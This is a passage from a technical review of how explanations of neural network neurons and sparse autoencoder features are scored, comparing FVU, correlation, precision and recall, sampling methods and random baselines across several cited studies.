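Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but not how they work together. In their account, the standard matrices move five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space onto one another, just as the permutation moves the five items. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete set needs 25 neurons. All 25 must measure the vectors against the same reference direction.

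Chughtai and colleagues had been surprised that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The size of a complete set of neurons explains this difference, which a score for single neurons could not. A complete set takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers. It also calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right on that input. If the explanation is vague or incomplete, the limit is too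 large to prove anything.

Researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. Most of the others got a guarantee of 0%. In many of these, the reference direction varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing.

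Wu and colleagues found neurons that fitted both earlier descriptions in every network they examined, yet they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Those networks differed from the rest in how their neurons combined, which the FVU of an individual neuron doesn't measure. They are cautious about interpreting the failures, because a guarantee of 0% may just mean that the proof was too loose, and the coset account is partly correct.

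### Formulas from the weights

A researcher can calculate a formula from the network's weights instead of fitting one to activations. Belrose and Rigg did this for the linear approximation of their digit classifier, assuming that the inputs follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions with the same means and covariances as the real images. The linear formula's FVU rose sharply between about 500 and 1,000 training steps, while the quadratic formula's stayed nearly constant. They take this to mean that the network was starting to use relationships between pairs of pixels.

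In the first few hundred training steps, the FVU of both formulas fell, which suggested that the network was getting simpler. But this dip disappeared when the predicted probabilities were compared using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Whether the network seems to become simpler early in training therefore depends on how one measures the error.

Their causal test was more convincing. They removed from every image the ten directions that the linear formula uses. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell almost to chance.

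### Addition in a language model

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar formulas in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered 80.5% correctly. They modelled each important neuron's preactivation, the number that enters its nonlinearity, as

N(a, b) = Σₜ cₜt + Σₜ Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)

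where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and the period T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. That is three straight-line terms and 12 waves, each with its own height and shift, for a total of 27 adjustable numbers. Because the formula has no separate constant, fitting it doesn't guarantee a zero offset as the 13-term polynomial does.

The experiment kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set all the others to their average values. With its true preactivations, this reduced model got 80% of the prompts right. With the formulas' values instead, it kept roughly 75% of that performance. This splice test doesn't measure FVU, but the fit is clearly looser than in the one-layer transformer, where replacing most of the neurons hardly affected the loss.

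Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds by rotation too. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that step. Their formula includes a wave in a + b, so a good fit shows that information about the sum has reached the neuron, without showing how earlier layers computed the sum. They also mention that small transformers can add using a different method, the Pizza algorithm, and that GPT-J might combine several methods.

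## Scoring a written explanation of a neuron

A formula predicts activations in the neuron's own units, whereas a written explanation such as "days of the week" needs a simulator to turn it into numbers. Bills and colleagues automated this conversion in 2023 for every neuron in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### The simulation procedure

According to Bau Lab, GPT-2 XL was run on 50,000 pieces of text. GPT-4 read the 20 that most activated a given neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. Given only the explanation and some text, it rated each token from 0 to 10 for how strongly the neuron should fire.

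The simulator gives a probability for each rating, and the prediction is the average rating weighted by these probabilities. If it gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

Their code can record three scores. One is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and another is R². The third uses absolute errors:

1 − (mean of |true − predicted|) / (mean of |true|)

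This score compares the predictions with always predicting zero, whereas R² compares them with always predicting the mean, so the two can disagree. For the neuron that outputs 5 on two of ten inputs and 0 on the rest, predicting 0 everywhere scores 0 by absolute error, and predicting the mean everywhere scores −0.6. By squared error, predicting the mean is better.

The code uses correlation as its preferred score and computes it over the tokens of all the excerpts together, which can give a different result from averaging the correlation within each excerpt. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on half the tokens in each of five excerpts and on none in five others. A simulator that gives every token in the first five excerpts the same high rating, and every other token the same low rating, gets a correlation of 0.58, even though its ratings don't distinguish between tokens within an excerpt.

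### Why correlation became the headline score

The 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary, so R² computed on the raw ratings would mostly measure how much that scale differs from the neuron's real range. The code can calibrate the ratings by converting them to real activations, but correlation doesn't require this.

Newer methods still use correlation. *NeuronScope*, for example, splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into several meanings, revises the explanation of each, and reports a higher correlation with the true activations as evidence of improvement.

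The tradeoff is that correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, and it is unaffected only by linear differences in scale. If the true activations on three tokens are 0, 0.4 and 4, and the simulator rates them 0, 5 and 10, the order is right but the correlation is 0.91 rather than 1.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions would explain after the best possible recalibration:

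| Correlation | Variance explained, at best | Lowest possible FVU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.19 |

A score of 0.8 therefore leaves at least 36% of the variance unexplained, and an explanation needs a correlation of about 0.71 to account for half of it.

The score also depends on the simulator, because a good explanation gets a low score if GPT-4 misapplies it. Bau Lab reports that larger simulators did better but that even the best did not do as well as people.

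### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. At least 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or higher, but most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations raised scores, as did using a more capable model to write the explanations, but people still wrote better ones.

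According to a secondhand figure, explanations capture more than half the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That looks about right as a count of neurons with correlations above roughly 0.7. Bau Lab mentions that a score of 0.718 is higher than those of about 98.5% of the neurons, which would leave around 4,600 above it if that percentage covers the whole network. But "half the variance" overstates how good the explanations are, because it assumes the best recalibration and refers to variance in a small sample that contains far more firings than ordinary text.

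The 0.718 comes from an experiment to find directions that are easier to explain than neurons. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to match the simulated activations. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, a correlation that corresponds to 2% of the variance.

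### Top-and-random sampling

Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no firings. The usual score therefore comes from a top-and-random sample, which for GPT-2 XL meant five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. So OpenAI treats a score of 0.8 as a sign that, in GPT-4's judgement, an explanation covers most of what the neuron does on its strongest inputs, which is a weaker claim than covering most of what it does on ordinary text.

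A top-and-random sample is a poor test of whether an explanation is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

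### Precision and recall of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. They measured precision (the fraction of cases the explanation covers in which the neuron fires) and recall (the fraction of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers).

To test precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. The recall test used text from a large corpus that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid in a manual check.

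Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. In the sentences shown, for example, the neuron supposedly for days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

How bad are these numbers in terms of variance? For a neuron that is either silent or fires at one fixed strength, let p be the fraction of inputs on which it fires, q the fraction on which the explanation predicts a firing, and s the fraction on which both happen. The correlation is

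r = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

When firings and predictions are both rare, this is close to s/√(pq). Since s/p is the recall and s/q is the precision,

r² ≈ precision × recall

A precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 would give a correlation of about 0.57 and explain 32% of the variance, half the 64% that a score of 0.8 suggests.

This conversion is rough, and probably somewhat harsh. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a firing, so an explanation loses as much recall for missing an activation of 0.01 as for missing one of 10. Missing the smaller one barely changes correlation or FVU. Their precision test also gives every word on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, however rare it is in real text. Still, neither choice easily explains the failure on "Thursday".

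Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, within that range, a score of 0.95 did not indicate a better explanation than a score of 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their explanations. For a neuron said to represent years, they could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is", set the neuron to the activation it has for another year, and check whether the model's answer changed to match. They found little or no effect. An explanation can therefore predict a neuron's activations without showing that the model uses the neuron for that concept.

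### Does correlation favour broad explanations?

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open-source language models, objects that simulation scoring favours explanations that are too broad. Its example is an SAE feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the activations after "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every activation but also many other uses of the word. According to EleutherAI, a simulator could follow this broad explanation, predict activation on every "stop", and still get a high correlation.

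Whether that is true depends on the text. Suppose a fifth of all uses of "stop" activate the feature. On ordinary text, the broad explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so its correlation is about 0.45. If the narrow explanation covers half the activations and is always right, its correlation is about 0.71, so it scores higher. But in a top-and-random sample, the top excerpts contain "don't stop" and "won't stop", while the few random ones rarely contain "stop" at all, so the broad explanation looks almost perfect. The objection is therefore correct about the procedure researchers use, but the problem comes mainly from the sampling rather than the correlation.

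EleutherAI tried two cheaper tests. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The average of the two scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation.

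EleutherAI acknowledges that these tests don't remove the bias, because random passages are still weak counterexamples. Passages that activate similar features might be better counterexamples. For the explanation "the word stop", these could be passages in which "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't".

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. Their starting point is that a score should get worse when someone damages a correct explanation. They begin with a list of the inputs that match the explanation and damage it in two ways:

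- The missing labels test deletes each match with a probability of one half, which makes the explanation too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds random wrong matches until there are about twice as many as before, which makes it too broad.

A scoring method passes if the damage lowers the score by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. The 0.001 threshold is very lenient. Both tests used real neurons from vision and language models and idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

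Five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. IoU is the number of inputs that both match the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows the share of real neurons whose score fell.

| Scoring method | Half the labels deleted | Wrong labels added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
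| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Extra labels in an explanation don't lower its recall, because they never make it miss a firing. Many studies can't detect these labels because they measure only recall, by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the explanation fits them.

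AUC is the probability that a random input on which the neuron fires gets a higher prediction than a random input on which it is silent, with ties counting as half. It fails as a score because most neurons rarely fire, so AUC barely drops when an explanation predicts firing on too many inputs. If a neuron fires on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled as firing adds false positives on only 0.1% of the silent inputs, and AUC falls from 1 to 0.9995.

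Correlation passes the tests easily but fails with top-and-random sampling, which is evidence that the sampling causes the bias. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the ordering, fails both tests because it depends mostly on the many inputs that neither match the explanation nor activate the neuron. Anthropic's researchers used rank correlation on top-and-random samples when they scored explanations of SAE features in 2023 and 2024.

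Oikarinen and colleagues call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, so they also used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each method scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation had the highest average, 0.88. Cosine similarity got 0.87, though it is sensitive to the neuron's average activation. Correlation on top-and-random samples got 0.66.

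### How FVU would do

None of the 18 methods is squared error, R² or FVU, but we can work out how FVU would respond using an example from Oikarinen and colleagues' explanation of the problem with recall. A neuron outputs 1 for pets and 0 for everything else, and the dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The mean output is 0.5, so the total squared distance from the mean is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. If an explanation predicts 1 for every image it matches and 0 for the others, each mistake adds 1/1.5 to the FVU.

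| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision. FVU and IoU both rank "pet" highest, but FVU ranks "cat" above "animal" while IoU does the opposite.

The predictions in this example have the right scale, which is a big assumption for a written explanation. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. The next table shows the results of the two sanity checks for a perfect explanation, first when the prediction for each match is 5 and then when it is 10, the simulator's top rating.

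| Labels | FVU, predicting 5 | FVU, predicting 10 | Correlation | FVU after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 correct | 0 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 deleted | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 100 wrong ones added | 1.01 | 5.05 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

With the right scale, FVU passes both tests and penalizes extra labels more than missing ones, whereas correlation penalizes the two almost equally.

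When the predictions are twice as large as they should be, FVU fails the missing labels test. For an activation of 5, predicting 10 and predicting 0 both give an error of 5, so deleting a correct label doesn't change the score. If the predictions were even larger, deleting correct labels would improve the score. A researcher who used raw ratings to choose between explanations could therefore choose the least informative one.

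Recalibration solves this. The recalibrated FVU is 1 − r², so it ranks explanations exactly as correlation does, provided that the correlations are positive. It should therefore pass both tests wherever correlation passes comfortably. (Squaring shrinks differences between correlations close to zero, so a few badly explained neurons might miss the 0.001 threshold.)

FVU doesn't reflect errors that a top-and-random sample misses, though. With 100 wrong labels among the 10,000 inputs, there is a 78% chance that 25 random inputs include none of them, in which case both the correlation and FVU would be perfect.

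### Beyond the top activations

Human raters could avoid the bias by labelling every input, but for a dataset of 50,000 images this would cost about $600 per explanation, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Top Activations*. They reduced the cost of an accurate estimate about 40-fold in two ways.

One method was to choose the images more carefully. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, predicts which images fit the explanation. Raters mostly see images that are likely to contribute heavily to the correlation, based on that prediction and the neuron's activation, along with some images chosen uniformly at random. Weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the result still estimates the correlation over all images.

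The other was to allow for raters' mistakes. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a single rater would wrongly mark about 30 images as containing it for every one marked correctly. Even a perfect explanation of a neuron that fires on exactly the images containing the concept would then have a correlation of only 0.13. The study therefore combined three ratings per image with SigLIP's prediction to estimate the probability that the concept was present.

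*Beyond Top Activations* compared five explanation methods in a human study of 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, at a total cost of $2,160. The best method was Linear Explanations, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024). It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, though the human study limited it to one concept per neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the method's success to being the only one that tries to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, two newer methods that use large language models, focus on the top activations and did no better than simpler methods.

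The best average correlation was about 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 explains at most 4% of the variance. The raters may be partly responsible for the low scores. The average for Linear Explanations was 0.12 on both networks with a simple majority vote, but 0.18 on one and 0.25 on the other when SigLIP's guesses were included. The ranking of the methods changed less than the scores, so the study is better evidence about which method is best than about how much of a typical neuron's activity can be explained. A few neurons had much higher correlations than average, including one for mountain goats at above 0.5.

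Longer explanations also scored higher. In an automated evaluation on one of the networks, Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.24 when using one concept per neuron and 0.38 when using between four and five. Even the higher correlation corresponds to a small share of the variance, and the longer explanations are harder to understand.

### When to report correlation, FVU or both

Correlation is the better main score for a simulator's raw ratings, but researchers should compute it on ordinary text or a suitably weighted sample. Reporting r² as well shows how much of the variance remains unexplained, as long as they describe r² as a best case.

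To claim that an explanation accounts for, say, 60% of the variance, a researcher needs to compute an FVU on documents they did not use to fit the conversion from ratings to activations. They also need this FVU to compare a written explanation with a formula or an SAE, whose predictions are already in units of activation.

Some newer methods have a language model describe an activation and then regenerate it from the description. FVU suits these methods because they output an activation rather than a rating. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this measure is insensitive to individual false claims in the description. If changing a claim doesn't change the regenerated activation, the FVU is the same whether the claim is true or false.

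When the predictions do have units, both the correlation and the FVU are worth reporting, because together they show how much of the error comes from the wrong scale or offset. For instance, with a correlation of 0.8 and an FVU of 0.50, recalibration could remove 0.14 of the FVU. Reducing the remaining 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) would require a better explanation or a better simulator.

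## Comparing sparse autoencoders, transcoders and neurons

An SAE can have an FVU of 0 without making activations any easier to interpret. For example, the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. An SAE with 4,608 features, one for positive and one for negative values on each dimension, could copy every activation vector exactly. But roughly 2,304 features would be active on every token, and each would repeat one of the original numbers. At the other extreme, an SAE that never activates any feature always gives the same output, so its FVU can't be below 1. An SAE's FVU therefore means little without its L0, the average number of features active per input, and SAEs are better compared by how quickly FVU falls as L0 rises.

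### A fair comparison

Suppose one SAE has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 100, and an SAE of a different design has an FVU of 0.22 at an L0 of 60. These numbers don't show which design is better. To find out, a researcher should train several SAEs of each design at different L0s and plot FVU against L0. If the first design has an FVU of 0.24 at an L0 of 60, it is worse at that sparsity. If the curves cross, the better design depends on how many active features a person is willing to read.

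The SAEs should also have the same dictionary width, meaning the total number of features. With one active feature per input, an SAE with 16,384 features can choose among 16,384 directions, and a wider one can choose among a million. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every training vector would have an FVU of 0 on its training data with an L0 of 1. (K-means clustering is a milder version of this, which is partly why it explains so much variance.)

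The language model, layer, place within the layer, text, token positions and formula for FVU all have to match too. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that the error of their SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B rose rapidly from almost zero over the first few tokens of a text, so a researcher who leaves out the start of each text will probably get a higher FVU for the same SAE. The version of the model also matters. On responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base version had a higher FVU than SAEs trained on the chat version.

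### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately, with 16,384 to about a million features each. Lieberum and colleagues' main measure was the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the true activations. They used FVU, calculated with the pooled formula, as a secondary measure. At a given L0, FVU was roughly the same for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

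Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but some of that improvement could come from longer training. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion.

Gemma Scope 2 makes comparisons at a fixed L0 easier than the original Gemma Scope did. For the original, the researchers set the weight of a sparsity penalty, which determined L0 only indirectly. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose a target L0 and penalised the squared difference between it and the number of active features. They released SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features and target L0s of 10 and 100 for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Four layers of each model have a finer grid of SAEs, with up to a million features and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. For the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, raising either the number of features or L0 improved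 reconstruction and had little effect on how well a language model could describe the features.

### Why transcoders need their own comparison

A transcoder and an SAE for the same MLP output predict the same vector, but only the SAE takes that vector as input. The one with the lower FVU therefore isn't necessarily the better explanation.

For example, suppose an MLP multiplies two numbers, u and v, as a gated neuron does. An SAE can copy the product with two features, one for positive values and one for negative values, with only one active at a time. Its FVU is then 0, however complicated the calculation was. A transcoder has to build the product from features that each apply a threshold to a weighted sum of u and v. If u and v are independent and both average zero, no weighted sum of the two correlates with uv. A linear prediction then has an FVU of 1, and the transcoder needs many features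 to approximate the product piece by piece. Its higher FVU partly measures how hard the MLP's calculation is to imitate.

A high L0 doesn't guarantee a low FVU for a transcoder, because it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input and so can't reproduce its target by copying its input. FVU is also a poor basis for comparing a transcoder with a residual-stream SAE, because the two predict different vectors.

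Lieberum and colleagues compared transcoders with MLP-output SAEs by their effect on the loss of Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the loss more, the reverse of an earlier result for GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including Gemma's gated MLPs, differences in training and a mistake in one of the implementations. By this measure, the SAEs were the better substitute for the MLP's output in this model, but they don't show how the MLP produced that output.

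Many of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also have a skip connection, which multiplies the MLP's input by a learned matrix and adds the result to the output. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowers FVU at a given L0. However, L0 doesn't count the matrix, which acts on every token. Even with no active features, a skip transcoder is still a linear approximation of the MLP, so its FVU could be well below 1. The fair baseline for its curve is the FVU of the best linear map alone, because only the reduction below that is due to the features.

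### The variance that wider dictionaries leave unexplained

Wider SAEs have a lower FVU at the same L0, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that some variance would remain unexplained however wide the SAE. They studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which also removes the massive activations at the start.

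For each SAE, they subtracted the reconstruction from the true activation to get an error vector. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the activation, using 150,000 of the vectors, and tested it on the rest. The part that the map predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Dividing the squared length of the remainder by the variance of the activations gives the nonlinear FVU.

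The split is useful because features the SAE hasn't learned tend to appear as linear error, while mistakes in how it uses the features it has tend to appear as nonlinear error. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, both never negative, and the SAE has one feature, which copies the first dimension when it is above 1 and outputs zero otherwise. The SAE has no feature for the second dimension, so the error there equals the activation and a linear map predicts it perfectly. On the first dimension, the error equals the activation up to 1 and then drops to zero, which no straight line can match.

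For SAEs with an L0 of about 60, total FVU followed the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the dictionary width. The nonlinear FVU stayed close to 0.122 at every width. The part of the error that shrinks as W grows must therefore be linear, and Engels and colleagues attribute it to absent features, meaning features that a wider SAE would learn. The curve gives the following breakdown:

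| Width | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will explain more than about 81% of the variance with 60 active features. Halving the error due to absent features takes nearly nine times as many features. An SAE with a million features already has most of the benefit of width, and making it wider could lower its FVU by at most 0.033. Raising L0 reduces the nonlinear error but gives a person more features to read on every token.

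The floor of 0.186 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from seven widths, and the widest SAEs were trained on four times as much data as the narrowest, which could have changed the shape of the curve. Engels and colleagues also found that the nonlinear FVU was less constant in two other layers of the same model and two layers of Gemma 2 2B, where it fell somewhat as the SAEs became wider, though they had few SAEs for those layers.

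Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of error are different. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from a 16,384-feature SAE, the FVU was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best set of active features lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of features by the encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

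The interpretation is less certain than the measurement. One test of it used an SAE's own output as artificial data, so that the true features were known, and added controlled amounts of noise. The estimate of the nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction and only 0.14 with the noise added to the data. But the method failed on artificial data made from random directions, where the supposedly constant remainder changed as features were removed, even without any noise.

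Other researchers have also found floors. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a curve for SAEs trained on GPT-4 in which the normalised error approaches 0.09 as training compute grows. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 is easier to explain than Gemma, since the sparsity and the training differ. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) covers 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across 68 layers and relates the floor to the shape of the activations. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate it. In the layers with SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor, the floor was higher where the surface was more curved and had more dimensions. A floor measured in one layer may therefore not hold in another.

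### Better features with worse reconstruction

SAEs with lower FVU at the same L0 don't always have more useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) is a set of eight evaluations, and its March 2025 update compared seven SAE designs at three widths and six levels of sparsity. One of them, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of features and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. At L0s between 20 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. The differences were clearest with about 65,000 features and might disappear in smaller SAEs.

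One of these measures, feature absorption, shows how a plot of FVU against L0 can make a worse set of features look better. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is the same with one fewer active feature, so L0 falls while FVU stays the same. However, the "starts with S" feature now has an exception that people couldn't predict from its description.

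The five wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on four measures and were near the best on a fifth. Two of the four are targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP tests whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that category. SCR tests whether removing the features for something irrelevant, such as gender, stops a classifier from relying on it.

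Chanin found that both scores can get worse as an SAE trains. He also tested SCR on artificial activations with known features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored better than a perfect SAE built from the true features. He recommends against using either score.

The other two named measures on which Matryoshka SAEs won are absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and RAVEL, which did better in the audit. RAVEL tests, for example, whether changing some features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving the language there as French. The overall RAVEL score was among the few measures that distinguished similar SAEs. These results still give some reason to prefer Matryoshka SAEs despite their slightly worse reconstruction.

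In their comparison, Karvonen and colleagues also found little benefit from designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction. These designs were often hard to tell apart on the other measures. A drop in FVU of a percentage point or two at the same L0 is therefore weak evidence of better features, even when it is far too large to be due to chance.

### Random baselines

An FVU is also hard to judge without knowing what an SAE with random parts would get. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These are the results for one common design, the JumpReLU SAE, with an L0 of 160:

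| Version | Variance explained | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Feature directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An SAE can explain 58% of the variance with random directions instead of learned ones, because it has so many that the encoder can usually find a combination that roughly matches the activation's direction. An SAE that explains 60% of the variance at a similar width and L0 might therefore have learned almost nothing about which directions the model uses.

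Korznikov and colleagues put more weight on the 0.79, which is close to the score for full training. I think that result is less damaging than it looks. "Near" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component up to 0.6 times the feature's length. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so if a feature has a similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction, training has moved it a long way toward that direction. The versions with fully random parts are a cleaner test, and full training clearly beat them, removing nearly two thirds of the variance that random directions left unexplained.

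FVU separated trained from random SAEs better than some measures that sound more meaningful. One such measure is how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. On this test, SAEs of a different design, called BatchTopK, had an accuracy of 0.70 at an L0 of 225 whether their directions were trained or random. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

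Another baseline is an SAE trained in the usual way on a language model with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with Pythia-1B and found that SAEs for the trained model generally scored much higher, except on TPP. They caution that most of their measures are suited to comparing SAEs for the same model. FVU is also hard to compare between models, because a random model's activations have a different variance and may be easier or harder to compress.

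### Known features

Researchers can use artificial activations to check directly whether an SAE with a low FVU has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made each vector of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 active features out of 3,200. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of features and L0.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs had nearly the same FVU, about 0.29 (71% of the variance explained), even though they recovered very different shares of the true features. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43%, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%. The features that the SAEs recovered were nearly all among the most common, which contribute most to the squared error.

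The gap was even larger when every feature was equally common. The BatchTopK SAE, which chooses the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features, so it was possible to recover them.

This artificial data is more crowded than a real model's activations, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in 2,304 for the Gemma SAEs. Crowding makes it easier to build the same vector from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder, because real features also occur together in complicated ways. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 7 to 9% can't be used as an estimate for real SAEs. The experiment does show that two SAEs with the same width, L0 and FVU can differ greatly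 in how many true features they contain.

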